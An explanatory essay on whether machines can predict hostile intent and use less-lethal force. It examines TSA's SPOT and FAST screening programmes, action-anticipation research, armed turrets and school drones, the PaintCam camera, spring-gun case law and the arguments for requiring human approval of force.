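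A 54% success rate provides only weak evidence. If an observer is right 54% of the time about liars and about honest people alike, a verdict of "lying" multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of 54 ÷ 46, or about 1.17. At the illustrative gate, where 1 person in 10,000 is an attacker, the verdict would raise the probability that someone is an attacker to only about 1 in 8,500. Even this small increase assumes that lying and planning an attack are the same thing. The auditors found very little research on whether behaviour reveals an intention to do harm.

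They also cite a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Officers there referred a higher share of the passengers chosen for their behaviour than of those chosen at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers of similar appearance. The researchers concluded that the officers' apparent success was "more the result of profiling".

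The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, had commissioned its own study to validate SPOT. Published in 2011, it compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had selected using SPOT's points system with 71,589 whom they were supposed to select at random. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. None of the definitions, which included carrying forged papers, carrying a serious prohibited item and being arrested, required a plan to attack anyone.

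The comparison was also unfair to random selection. Suppose officers searched a passenger at four points and called the police at six (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger selected by SPOT would start the search with at least four points and need at most two more for officers to call the police, while a randomly selected passenger might start with none and need all six. Since an arrest required the police, the scoring alone would produce more arrests in the SPOT group. The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, so they may have searched the randomly selected ones less carefully. At one airport, officers called out whatever numbers came to mind instead of following the random procedure.

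When GAO reanalysed the study's data, 18 of 41 behavioural signs were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, and 20 were more common among low-risk passengers. The second figure is weak evidence because GAO judged the data too unreliable for this kind of analysis, and because everyone in the data had already seemed suspicious enough to be searched, which can distort comparisons between signs.

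The auditors found more reliable evidence that officers differed widely in how often they referred passengers. Over two years, the rate ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of work, and the airport where an officer worked accounted for more of the variation than any other factor the auditors measured. TSA suggested that this was because airports have different passengers and different police. But 21 of the 25 officers interviewed said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently, so the same behaviour might add to a passenger's score at one checkpoint but not at another.

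DHS rejected the recommendation to limit SPOT's funding. It argued that GAO's auditors had ignored favourable research left unpublished for security reasons, and that conditions in laboratory studies of lying were too unlike those in an airport. It also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not specifically try to identify liars or terrorists. The complaint about laboratory studies is reasonable. Mark Frank, a psychologist who supports behaviour detection, told Weinberger that too many of them used college students with little to lose. GAO replied that some of the research covered high-stakes situations, including a police interview with an accused murderer.

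If the laboratory studies are unrealistic, though, SPOT's accuracy is unknown, and unknown accuracy does not justify spending $200 million a year on it. If SPOT detected only fear, even perfect detection would have done little to identify dangerous people, because frightened travellers are common.

In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters until the agency reported evidence for its behavioural signs. TSA cut its list from 94 signs to 36 and eventually cited 178 sources for them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 of these were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 offered valid evidence, which supported 8 of the 36 signs. TSA ended the separate programme in fiscal 2017 and, according to GAO, moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening. Behaviour detection continued in some form, as GAO's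 2019 testimony, also titled *Aviation Security*, describes ordinary screeners trained in it.

### FAST and its volunteers

DHS pursued the idea that instruments might read behaviour better than people can. Its Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) was a walk-through portal that measured the body without touching it. Weinberger describes thermal cameras that detected small changes in facial temperature and a laser radar that measured heartbeat and breathing. Other sensors tracked blinking, gaze and movement. The first version measured people while they answered questions. The designers planned to later replace the questions with sounds or pictures, such as the face of a known terrorist, to provoke a reaction.

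FAST rested on the theory that "malintent", the programme's word for an intention to cause harm, produces physical signs that sensors can distinguish from ordinary stress. Techdirt (2008) quotes the researchers as claiming 78% accuracy in detecting malintent and 80% in detecting deception. In 2010 the programme's manager, Robert Burns, put laboratory accuracy for malintent in the mid-70s per cent. Weinberger's *Terrorist 'Pre-crime' Detector Field Tested in U.S.* puts it at around 70% a year later. The figures may come from different tests, so they don't prove that the system got worse.

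FAST's 78% success rate is far better than human observers' 54%, but it doesn't show how the errors divide between attackers and harmless people. If FAST were equally accurate for both, it would flag 22% of harmless people, or about 11,000 a day at an airport with 50,000 daily passengers. An alarm would multiply the odds of malintent by about 3.5, compared with 95 for the illustrative detector at the gate.

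Those laboratory results also came from volunteers. The experimenters told some of them to carry out a "disruptive act" and then checked whether the sensors picked them out. Because the experimenters knew who had received the instruction, they could tell whether each alarm was correct, which they cannot do with real travellers. But the volunteers who received it did not want to hurt anyone, and they knew that nobody would shoot them or send them to prison.

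Nobody can tell from tests on volunteers whether FAST would do better or worse with real attackers. Some attackers might be far more agitated than an actor and so easier to detect, but others may be calm because they have rehearsed, taken a drug or accepted that they will die. Harmless people also behave differently outside the laboratory. Tom Ormerod, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Weinberger that merely having an iris scan or a fingerprint read at immigration raises the heart rate of most legitimate travellers.

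The sensors may also have detected the strain of carrying out a secret task rather than hostile intent. A volunteer with a secret task has to remember it, hide it and wait for the moment to act, any of which could raise the pulse, while a volunteer with no task just walks through. A fairer experiment would give the second group a harmless secret, such as hiding a birthday present, and test whether the sensors could still tell the groups apart.

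Paul Ekman, the psychologist whose work on facial expressions influenced SPOT, called tests with pretend terrorists "totally bogus" because the actors do not have as much at stake as a real terrorist. He was defending SPOT from demands for such tests, but his objection applies equally to favourable results from role-play tests of FAST.

FAST's researchers made more careful claims than some of the publicity about them. Daniel Martin, who developed the malintent theory with his wife, Jennifer Martin, told Weinberger, "We have years yet to go." He and his colleagues had published a study of 40 Arabic-speaking men that linked an intention to deceive with a variation in heart rate. The study is a start, but its sample was small, and people deceive for many reasons besides planning violence. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, interviewed by Solomon in *Uncle Sam's 'Mal-intent'*,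 compared the theory to poker, where not every player has a reliable tell and tells differ from player to player.

In early 2011, DHS completed a first round of FAST tests outside the laboratory, at a large venue in the north-eastern United States that was not an airport. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation that later sued for records about the programme, the department refused to publish the results. Unpublished results can't be used as evidence that the system works or that it failed.

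### Anticipating actions from video

A gate is more likely to have cameras than a portal full of medical sensors. DHS considered cameras too, and its *Centralized Hostile Intent Privacy Impact Assessment* describes a plan to film trained actors and members of the travelling public for research on remote screening. Part of the appeal was that TSA could expand behaviour detection without a matching rise in staff costs.

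Computer scientists call the more general problem action anticipation. They take a video in which someone has labelled when each action starts, cut it off shortly before one of those moments, and give the software what remains. The gap between the last visible frame and the start of the action, called the anticipation time, is often about a second. For example, the software might receive several seconds of video of a cook holding a wet plate and have to predict "pick up towel".

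Many tests count a prediction as correct if the true action is among the software's five best guesses, because a cook could reasonably do several things next. That is sensible for a household robot but too lenient for a gate that can fire at people, because an attack might be only the fourth guess on a list that also includes waving and checking a phone.

Intent prediction for driverless cars is closer to the gate case. The software receives a short clip of a pedestrian near a road, perhaps half a second long, and predicts whether he will start to cross a second or two later. This yes-or-no forecast about a stranger is useful because a car that brakes for a man who stays on the pavement loses only a little time. Crossing is also easy for software to learn to predict, because thousands of people do it every hour, they seldom hide it, and the road shows where they are likely to go.

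Much of the research on violence in video concerns detection, in which software has to recognise punches or kicks that a clip already contains. A high score on that task doesn't show that the software can anticipate violence. To test anticipation, researchers would have to end the clips before the first blow and include many clips of arguments, hugs and horseplay that never became fights.

Forecasts of human action usually get harder as they reach further ahead, and better software can remove only part of the difficulty, because no camera can record a decision that a person has not yet made. Suppose a machine detects a man's present intention perfectly, but in any second there is a 10% chance that he changes his mind. Its forecast that he will attack would be right 90% of the time one second ahead, 59% five seconds ahead and 35% ten seconds ahead. The 10% is invented, and a determined attacker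 would be less likely to change his mind.

The heat beam can reach a running man nearly three minutes before he gets to the gate, and he may change his mind in that time. Even if he had only a 1% chance of doing so each second, a perfect reading of his intention at the start of the run would correctly predict an attack less than a fifth of the time. Waiting until he is close would improve the forecast, but it would use up the time that the beam's long range was meant to provide.

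### Why attacks are hard to learn

Software learns to predict a cook's next action from many examples, but recordings of the minutes before a real attack are scarce. In 2010 GAO suggested that TSA study airport video of people later charged with terrorism offences, to see whether they had shown any of the signs used in SPOT, its behaviour-detection programme. TSA agreed that this might help, but it did not own the cameras and often could not get the recordings. The footage might also have shown that terrorists do not generally behave distinctively.

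DHS also paid the American Institutes for Research to identify and validate signs of an imminent suicide attack. The researchers defined these as behaviour or physical features that an attacker displays during the operational phase of an attack. A sign's likelihood ratio also depends on how many harmless people display it. If 60% of bombers wore a heavy coat, the coat would be strong evidence in July but very weak evidence in January, when many other people wear one. Researchers therefore have to film and label crowds of ordinary people in the same place, season and circumstances.

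Actors can stage any number of attacks for training footage, but they perform what they and the director think an attack looks like. Software trained on this footage may learn to recognise staged attacks rather than real ones. It may also learn incidental details of the filming, such as a particular jacket or the spot where the actors waited for their cue. Testing the software on more footage of the same actors would not reveal these errors.

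A change of place can cause similar errors. A camera high on a wall shows the top of a man's head but hides his hands, which a camera at chest height would show. People also differ in how close they stand, how loudly they talk and whether they look officials in the eye. SPOT's designers recognised part of this problem and told officers to compare each passenger with what was normal at that checkpoint. Software would need to make the same local comparison, but a visitor, or someone with a tremor or autism, could still look abnormal.

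People who change their minds are also hard to label correctly. Suppose a man comes to the gate meaning to attack, sees a guard and goes home. Labelling him harmless teaches the software that his behaviour was innocent, but to label him an attacker, researchers need to know what he intended, and he is unlikely to tell them. Guards create the same difficulty when they step in early, because nobody learns what the person would otherwise have done.

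Attackers also adapt. Anyone who read the leaked SPOT sheet could practise standing loosely and keeping their hands away from their mouth. A gate that fires automatically would be even easier to study, because a group could send people past it with different walks and coats and see whom it hit. Harmless passers-by have no reason to rehearse, so over time they might look more suspicious than attackers.

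### What better models could change

A machine might still succeed where SPOT and FAST failed. Software can watch every camera at once without getting tired, and it can apply one standard at every gate, which SPOT's officers never did. It could combine posture, speech and the movements of companions in ways that a person scoring a sheet in 30 seconds cannot. In 2013 GAO acknowledged that automated systems combining several signals might eventually be effective, although they were then at an early stage.

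Prediction will probably improve soonest at recognising acts that have just begun. A model might detect from the movement of a man's shoulder and elbow that he has started to draw a weapon, half a second before a guard would notice. The model would be forecasting only a short way ahead from an act it had observed, and it could learn the mechanics from many ordinary throws, lunges and reaches.

Asking questions could also help. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, told Weinberger that structured interviews were more promising than silent observation, and GAO cites studies in which unexpected questions helped expose liars. A machine that can talk could ask the man why he has come. His answer would not justify firing at him, but it might clear up many false alarms without hurting anyone.

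A claim that software can foresee an attack needs a field test with the weapon disconnected. The system would watch a place where assaults happen fairly often, such as a street of late-night bars, and store each forecast with the time and the person it concerned. Staff would work as usual without seeing the forecasts, so that their reaction to an alarm could not provoke the trouble it predicted. Reviewers, who would not see the forecasts either, would then use the video to record who attacked, who did not, and when each attack began. Alarms after the first blow would count as detection, not prediction. An ethics board would have to approve the test, since the system might predict an injury that someone could have prevented if warned.

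The test would have to be large. At the illustrative gate, nine in ten alarms are right only if the system flags no more than about 1 harmless person in 95,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the system on about 285,000 harmless people with no false alarms. If 1 passer-by in 10,000 was an attacker, the same test would include only about 28 attacks, enough for a rough estimate of the share the system catches. The developers should then repeat the test in another town without retraining the software, and pay people to try to fool it.

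Successfully predicting fights outside bars would not show that planned attacks can be predicted, because a drunk who swings at a rival may behave quite differently from someone who has planned for months to attack a guarded compound. JASON, a Pentagon advisory group, made a similar criticism of earlier research in 2008, objecting to counting captured drug smugglers as evidence that observers could recognise terrorists.

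## Machines that already fire less-lethal munitions

Some machines connect a camera to a launcher, whereas the screening systems at airports could only send a traveller for a second inspection. The Israeli army has used turrets in the West Bank that fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and American schools have begun to install drones that spray pepper gel. In both cases a person chooses whom to hit. A Slovenian start-up has advertised a home security camera that can shoot paintballs at strangers without human approval, but the product may never have reached a customer.

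| Device | What senses | What triggers it | Who decides to fire | What it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Bank turrets | Cameras, with software that tracks a chosen person | A soldier's choice of target | A soldier in a guard tower | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets |
| Axon's school drone (proposal) | Microphones and cameras | The sound of gunfire | A police officer elsewhere | Electric shock |
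| Mithril's school drones | Cameras on the drone | A teacher's alarm | A pilot in Austin, Texas | Pepper gel |
| PaintCam Eve (prototype) | A camera with face recognition | A stranger who stays after a warning | The owner, or the camera alone | Paintballs or tear gas pellets |

### Turrets in the West Bank

In September 2022 the Israeli army mounted a weapon over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a West Bank city where soldiers and Palestinian residents often clash. It also put two turrets on a guard tower above the crowded Al-Aroub refugee camp nearby. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company that makes computerised gunsights, built the systems. The Hebron weapon can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, but the army said it would use only the bullets during the pilot, according to *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, an article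 republished by AURDIP, a French association of academics.

The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* describes how soldiers operate the turrets. A soldier inside a guard tower selects a person and a munition, and software keeps the barrel on that person, or on a particular part of his body, as he moves. After the soldier presses the button, the weapon may delay firing while the software accounts for distance, wind and movement. A weapon station from the same company doesn't fire until the chance of a hit passes a threshold the operator has set, according to Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter's AI-guided weapon station* (2026).

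The soldier therefore chooses the target, while the software controls when the shot is fired. If there is a delay, a man who was holding up a stone when the soldier pressed the button may have dropped it before the software finds a clear shot. The software calculates only whether the round will hit him, so it could still fire after he has stopped being a threat.

Some reports wrongly describe the turrets as fully autonomous. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, states that the weapon "autonomously tracks and fires at targets". Min (2022), in *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets*, calls the guns autonomous but also quotes Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, explaining that the gun fires when the soldier presses the trigger. It also quotes Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old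 resident of Al-Aroub, who said that the gun "fires by itself", though only after a soldier "presses a button or something". His description is understandable, since from the street he would see the gun turn and fire with nobody beside it.

The army and the manufacturer have an interest in stressing human control, but Human Rights Watch (2023), which opposes the turrets, also calls them remote-controlled. Under the definitions used for autonomous weapons, the soldier is in the loop.

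The army argues that the turrets protect both sides. It says soldiers stay out of danger, commanders can supervise them more easily, and better aim lets them hit "less sensitive" parts of the body and spare bystanders. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that systems with better aim and no emotion could reduce violence. He also warned that without international rules, somebody would eventually equip them for deadly force.

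Mor went further and told Min that the weapon cannot hit bystanders. That may be nearly true of well-aimed sponge-tipped bullets, although they can fly unpredictably. Tear gas, however, drifts and can reach bystanders. Residents of Al-Aroub complained mostly about the gas, saying that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the hillside in it and fired without warning. "We know not to open anything," said Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper who kept his doors and windows shut.

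In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro pointed out that hundreds of people pass the checkpoint and that any failure could affect many of them. He also feared that someone might misuse or hack the weapon. None of these accounts includes the number of rounds fired or people hurt, so they are not enough to show whether the turrets have reduced injuries, as the army expected, or made it easier to fire more often.

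Where the turrets sit on the ladder of triggers depends on the soldier. Witnesses described them firing at young people who were throwing stones and firebombs, which is an act in progress. Abu Hishesh said that a soldier might press the button on seeing "a little boy". If he is right, some shots followed a much weaker forecast, or none at all. The turret would work the same way in either case, because it cannot check why the soldier chose that person.

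The army called the system a test in 2022, and it is unclear how the test ended. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2023 that there were turrets in Bethlehem as well as Hebron. Who Profits, a research centre that tracks companies involved in the occupation, places the Bethlehem weapon on a watchtower over the Aida refugee camp. A photograph in Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) shows the Hebron turret still in place that year. Israel bought more of Smart Shooter's remote weapon stations in 2026. The Jerusalem Post reports that one of those contracts was for countering drones on the northern border, so the purchases do not show that the army has expanded its use of the turrets against crowds.

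### Axon's plan for Taser drones

On 2 June 2022, Axon, the Taser's manufacturer, announced that it would develop drones armed with Tasers and station them in schools. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, wrote that "now is the time to make this technology a reality" (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

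Smith had imagined such a system in a 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) summarises the fictional scene, set in a daycare centre. Software detects and locates gunshots and, together with a panic alarm, releases a small drone. The drone's camera scans for muzzle flashes, and police fire the Taser by remote control, two seconds after the sequence begins.

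Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The comparison supports waiting for an observed act, because a sprinkler opens when heat from a fire reaches it, not when someone who might start a fire walks in. Smith's drone would likewise respond to gunfire. Unlike a sprinkler, however, the drone has to target a particular person. A microphone can detect a shot without showing who fired it, and the police officer would have perhaps a second to pick out the gunman among running children. A mistake would also do more harm than a sprinkler going off by accident, because the drone could shock a child rather than ruin a carpet.

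Axon's ethics board of twelve outside advisers had spent more than a year on a narrower plan, under which police would have used the drone only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Nine members resigned after the school announcement. They objected that AI-powered surveillance would run constantly in schools and public places, that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings, and that Axon had not consulted them (Policing Project, *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, 2022). Axon halted the project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022).

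The resignations are sometimes useful as evidence of how experts view armed drones, but they don't show how experts view force based on predicted intent, because the plan was to respond to shootings. In a report the following January, the former members recommended that a human always make the decision to use force.

Axon estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but it did not share the analysis with The Markup. Police shootings in Chicago did not measurably fall after patrol officers received Tasers, which is a reason to doubt such estimates. In September 2023, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept and had no such drone for sale.

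### Mithril's drones in American schools

Another company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, has since put armed drones in a school. Its system also goes by the name Campus Guardian Angel. In *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, Reynolds (2026) reports plans to install it in at least nine schools: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, was the first to install it, at the end of the 2025–26 school year.

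The drones are stored in boxes in the hallways. A teacher who sees or hears an attack presses a button in the classroom or on a phone, which alerts professional pilots in Austin. According to Education Week (2026), the pilots steer using the drones' cameras and detailed maps of the building, and aim to confront the attacker within 15 seconds. According to the Washington Times (2025), they then order the attacker through a loudspeaker to drop the gun, and escalate if the attacker refuses. They can use strobe lights, sirens and pepper gel, or fly the drone into the attacker at 60 miles per hour.

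The last option is hard to call "nonlethal". The Washington Times reports that the drones weigh 4 to 6 pounds. At 60 miles per hour, one would hit about as hard as if it had been dropped from 37 metres, or roughly twelve storeys, ignoring air resistance. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) gives a lower top speed of 50 miles per hour, equivalent to a drop of about 25 metres. A plastic frame would absorb some of the blow. This force is easy to justify against a gunman who is killing children, but it would be a serious matter if the pilot hit the wrong person.

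The system responds to a reported attack, so in the case it was built for, it belongs on the rung of an act in progress, although a teacher, not a sensor, makes the first observation. The loudspeaker order also means something different here than it does at the imagined gate, where the man may have done nothing except keep walking. A gunman who ignores the pilot already has a weapon in his hand and has probably fired it.

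Justin Marston, Mithril's founder, told Reynolds that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if one of the students pulled a knife. That case requires more prediction, because a drawn knife may be the start of a stabbing or a frightened boy's attempt to make someone back away. The pilot, hundreds of miles from Florida, would have to judge which it was through a moving camera.

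Speed is the best argument for the drones. Marston says most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, and in Uvalde the police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom. A drone that arrived in 15 seconds could save many lives even if it only distracted the gunman. So far Mithril has tested the system in simulations, and Reynolds reports that no school has used it in a real shooting.

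Florida plans to count violent incidents at its three schools, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. These measures are unlikely to show whether the drones stop shootings. The Washington Post has recorded 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year, and the United States has roughly 100,000 public schools. At that average rate, there would be about one shooting every 700 years across nine schools. Even if the current rate were three times as high, there would be less than one every 200 years.

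False alarms are therefore likely to outnumber attacks. If a teacher at each school pressed the button by mistake once every ten years, and shootings occurred at the average rate, the nine schools would have about 600 mistaken alarms for every shooting. The ten-year figure is invented, but it shows how much depends on the pilot recognizing a false alarm. An alarm should send the drone to look, and the pilot should use force only after seeing an attack.

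Seeing a gun would not be enough to identify the shooter, because police officers carry them too. Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, told Reynolds that a pilot making a split-second decision might mistake an officer for the shooter, or hit a fleeing student. A drone that reaches the right corridor in 15 seconds leaves the pilot little time to tell these people apart. According to FindLaw, legal liability for such mistakes is uncertain.

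Accounts also differ on what the system detects by itself. OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School* (2026), another AI-generated summary, states that the drones "use AI gun detection". The news reports describe teachers raising the alarm and people flying the drones, and Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (October 2026) also describes remote pilots deploying them. If a school connected a gun detector to the drones, a phone or umbrella mistaken for a gun could launch one, though a pilot could still notice the error before using the pepper gel.

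### PaintCam Eve

In April 2024 a small Slovenian company, OZ-IT, announced PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that fires paintballs or tear gas pellets. Of the four devices, it is the closest to the machine at the imagined gate, because it can do everything from detection to firing without a person.

The camera compares faces with those the owner has approved. If a face does not match, it plays a warning that ends, "You have five seconds to leave the property!", according to The Next Web's *Intruders beware* (2024). In the company's promotional video, a stranger ignores the countdown and the camera automatically shoots him in the chest, according to Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*. Owners can instead have the camera send an alert to their phone and decide for themselves whether to shoot, according to the design magazine Core77. The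 company also says that the camera prompts the owner for a response when a stranger appears beside someone it recognises, such as a daughter's new boyfriend.

On the ladder, this is refusal to obey a warning. The camera detects that a person is on the property, is not on the approved list and has stayed for five seconds. Kicktraq's *PaintCam makes its mark with paintball-firing security camera* describes face recognition as a way to separate friends from people with "malicious intent", but face recognition can show only whether the owner has registered someone. To infer intent from that, the owner has to assume that strangers who stay are dangerous.

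Most strangers at a front door are delivery drivers, canvassers and neighbours, and many have a good reason to stay for more than five seconds, such as putting down a parcel. A child looking for a lost frisbee might not believe the voice. People walk about seven metres in five seconds at an ordinary pace, so a visitor ten metres up the drive could turn round immediately and still be on the property when the countdown ends.

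Staying might even be a sign of innocence. Suppose that 1,000 strangers approach a house in a year and one of them is a burglar. Burglars generally want to avoid attention, so perhaps only 20% would stay after a loud warning from a camera, while 30% of harmless visitors would stay because they are confused or busy. The likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67, so a stranger who stays is less likely to be a burglar than one who leaves. The camera would shoot about 300 harmless people a year and hit a burglar once in five years. Even if the burglar always stayed, it would shoot 300 harmless people for each burglar. These figures are invented, and many houses have a gate or a quiet garden where strangers seldom come, but the example shows that the two signs together can be very weak evidence that someone is a burglar.

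Popular Science found that the company listed face recognition only for the most expensive of three versions, so the cheaper two may not have it. It is not clear how those would tell a burglar from one of the owner's relatives.

There is little sign that the camera ever went on general sale. The company raised $79,666 from 57 backers by June 2024 and then moved to a second crowdfunding site, where Dumanić's *PaintCam Paintball & AI Detection Security Camera* lists 60 backers in total and estimates delivery in December 2024. In November 2025 the page still described the product as a prototype and warned that the team had "a working demo, not the final product". The company may have sent some units to backers without updating the page. Unless there is evidence that it did, PaintCam is better described as a design for an autonomous less-lethal weapon than as one in use.

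### The law of spring guns

Property owners used weapons that fired automatically long before anyone could connect them to a camera. A spring gun is a firearm rigged to fire when someone opens a door or trips a wire. It detects entry, and the owner assumes that whoever enters will be a thief.

In the English case *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), a spring gun shot someone who had not come to steal. A man who had lost flowers and roots to thieves had set the gun in his walled garden and put up no warning. When a neighbour's peahen flew into the garden, a 19-year-old offered to fetch it. He climbed the wall, called out and got no answer, then jumped down and set off the gun, which wounded him near the knee. The court held the gardener liable. Parliament had by then banned most spring guns.

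The best-known American case involved a real thief. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had broken into repeatedly over ten years. The couple boarded up the windows and put up "no trespassing" signs. In June 1967 Edward Briney tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. He first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. A month later Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot destroyed part of his shinbone and put him in hospital for 40 days.

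Katko pleaded guilty to a minor theft charge, but he also sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $30,000. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971) the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award, holding that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that is likely to kill or cause great bodily injury, unless the intruder is committing a violent felony or endangering someone's life. The signs did not help the Brineys because they did not mention the gun. Aiming the gun lower did not help either, because a shotgun fired at a leg from close range is still likely to maim.

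The defendant in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), Don Ceballos, lived above his garage in California. After a thief stole some of his tools, he found marks showing that someone had tried to force the garage door. He mounted a pistol inside and connected it to the door with a wire. Two unarmed boys, aged 15 and 16, came while he was out. When the older boy opened the door to steal from the garage, the pistol shot him in the face. A court convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

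Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot the boy if he had been at home. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the burglary had not threatened anyone with death or serious injury. It also held that a defendant could not escape conviction by showing that he could lawfully have fired the same shot in person. The court reasoned that an owner who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, but deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion". They endanger children, firefighters and police officers as well as burglars. If guilt depended on who opened the door, two people who set identical traps could receive opposite verdicts by luck.

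The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law by the American Law Institute, separates deadly from non-deadly devices.

| | Device likely to kill or seriously injure | Device not likely to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement rule | Section 85 | Section 84 |
| When an owner may use it | Only if the intrusion is in fact one that the owner, if present, could lawfully have stopped with the same harm | If it is a reasonable and necessary way to keep intruders out, and is either customary or comes with reasonable efforts to warn people |
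| Typical example | Spring gun | Barbed wire |

Because of the words "in fact", the owner bears the risk of a wrong prediction. People who defend themselves in person can sometimes avoid liability if they reasonably but mistakenly believed they were in danger. Under section 85, the owner of a spring gun has no such excuse. A company that set a deadly device to fire at a 95% probability of attack would therefore be liable to the 5% of people it shot who were not going to attack, even if the 95% figure was correct.

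### Whether recognising faces answers the objection

PaintCam normally does much less harm than the Brineys' shotgun, and it gives a warning. Both differences matter legally, so a court might treat PaintCam under section 84. A paintball that would only bruise the chest can blind a person if it hits an eye, and tear gas could be dangerous to someone with severe asthma.

Section 84 also shows that a device can be lawful without having any discretion, since farmers may use barbed wire. But barbed wire is visible and hurts only people who press against it. They can step back, much as volunteers in the heat-beam trials could step out of the beam. PaintCam shoots at people who are standing still, and perhaps at people who are already leaving, but too slowly. It needs more discretion than a fence because its targets have less control over the injury.

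Face recognition provides some of that discretion. It should stop the camera from shooting the owner's children, whom a spring gun would shoot like anyone else. But the owner also needs to know why a stranger has come, and recognizing faces doesn't establish that. The California court worried about other people's children, firefighters and police officers, who are unlikely to be on a homeowner's approved list. The young man who went after the peahen would not have been on it either.

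More capable software could do better. Current AI models can recognise a parcel, a uniform or a small child in most pictures, and they can hold a conversation. A camera that asked the young man what he wanted, understood his answer and let him look for the bird would no longer be a device "without discretion" in the ordinary sense. The remaining objection would be a practical one about how often it misunderstood people, which developers could measure in a field test. PaintCam falls far short of this because it gives a stranger a five-second countdown and no way to explain himself.

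Even a machine that judged strangers well would have no more authority than its owner. Under section 77 of the Restatement, an owner may use moderate force to end a trespass if it appears necessary, usually after asking the intruder to leave. If the visitor had a legal right to be there, as a firefighter would at a burning house, the owner is generally liable even for a reasonable mistake, unless the visitor caused it. If the machine hit a firefighter in the eye with a paintball, it would be no defense that the camera had no record of the firefighter's face.

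Predicting intent is also of little use under these rules. An owner may use moderate force against a trespasser only if he has refused to leave, and does not have to show that he was planning anything worse. Severe force is lawful only if the intrusion really threatened someone's life, whatever the software predicted. To stay within the law, an owner would therefore gain more from a camera that could recognise lawful visitors than from one that claimed to detect malice.

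The objection to spring guns is weaker against a device that causes only bruises and can tell residents from strangers, but it still applies if the device shoots every stranger who stays for more than five seconds. The simplest remedy is to use PaintCam's existing setting that requires the owner's approval before each shot. An owner who looks carefully at the screen before pressing the button can then see that the intruder is a boy with a frisbee.

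## Whether human approval prevents wrongful force

PaintCam's approval setting protects a visitor only if the owner notices the camera's mistake before pressing the button. Every system that requires human approval has the same limit. School security staff have had to catch such mistakes when reviewing gun alerts, as have missile crews with about a minute to question a computer and participants in psychology experiments. Some of these people rejected nearly every false alarm, and others approved the computer's mistakes.

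### Why a person should approve each shot

Human Rights Watch argues that judging whether force is necessary requires understanding the context, and that machines do this poorly. A police officer can notice a man's tone and expression, relate to him as a fellow human and talk to him until he calms down. It also points out that people may not know how to act in front of an armed machine. A lost visitor who would answer a guard's question might freeze or back away from a launcher, and the software might then score his fear as hostility.

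The case for human approval is stronger for a guard at the gate than for a reviewer at a distant screen. People are poor at judging strangers' intentions from behaviour alone, as the research on SPOT showed, and software may eventually do it as well as they do, although Human Rights Watch doubts this. But the guard can also walk over and ask the person what they want, which a reviewer with only a video clip cannot do.

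In a 2016 article, *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"*, the philosopher Peter Asaro accepted that engineers might design a police robot to recognise raised hands. But the rules on police force also require judgements about how serious a threat is and whether something milder would work, and he doubted that designers could program a robot to make them. He concluded that robots should not use violent force on people.

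Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and bear responsibility for each life lost. He later extended his concerns to policing. Someone who has to answer for an injury has a reason to hesitate, and hesitating can prevent a mistake, because a man who looks dangerous may stop or show his hands a few seconds later.

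Human Rights Watch expects an accountability gap if no human approves the use of force. Prosecutors would struggle to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they could not understand, and victims would struggle to sue its programmers. If someone approved the force, a court can question that person, but blaming them is fair only if they had a real chance to refuse.

Human Rights Watch considers an approval button insufficient. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and requiring "meaningful human control" over all other autonomous weapons. Among other things, operators would have to understand how the system works and be able to intervene.

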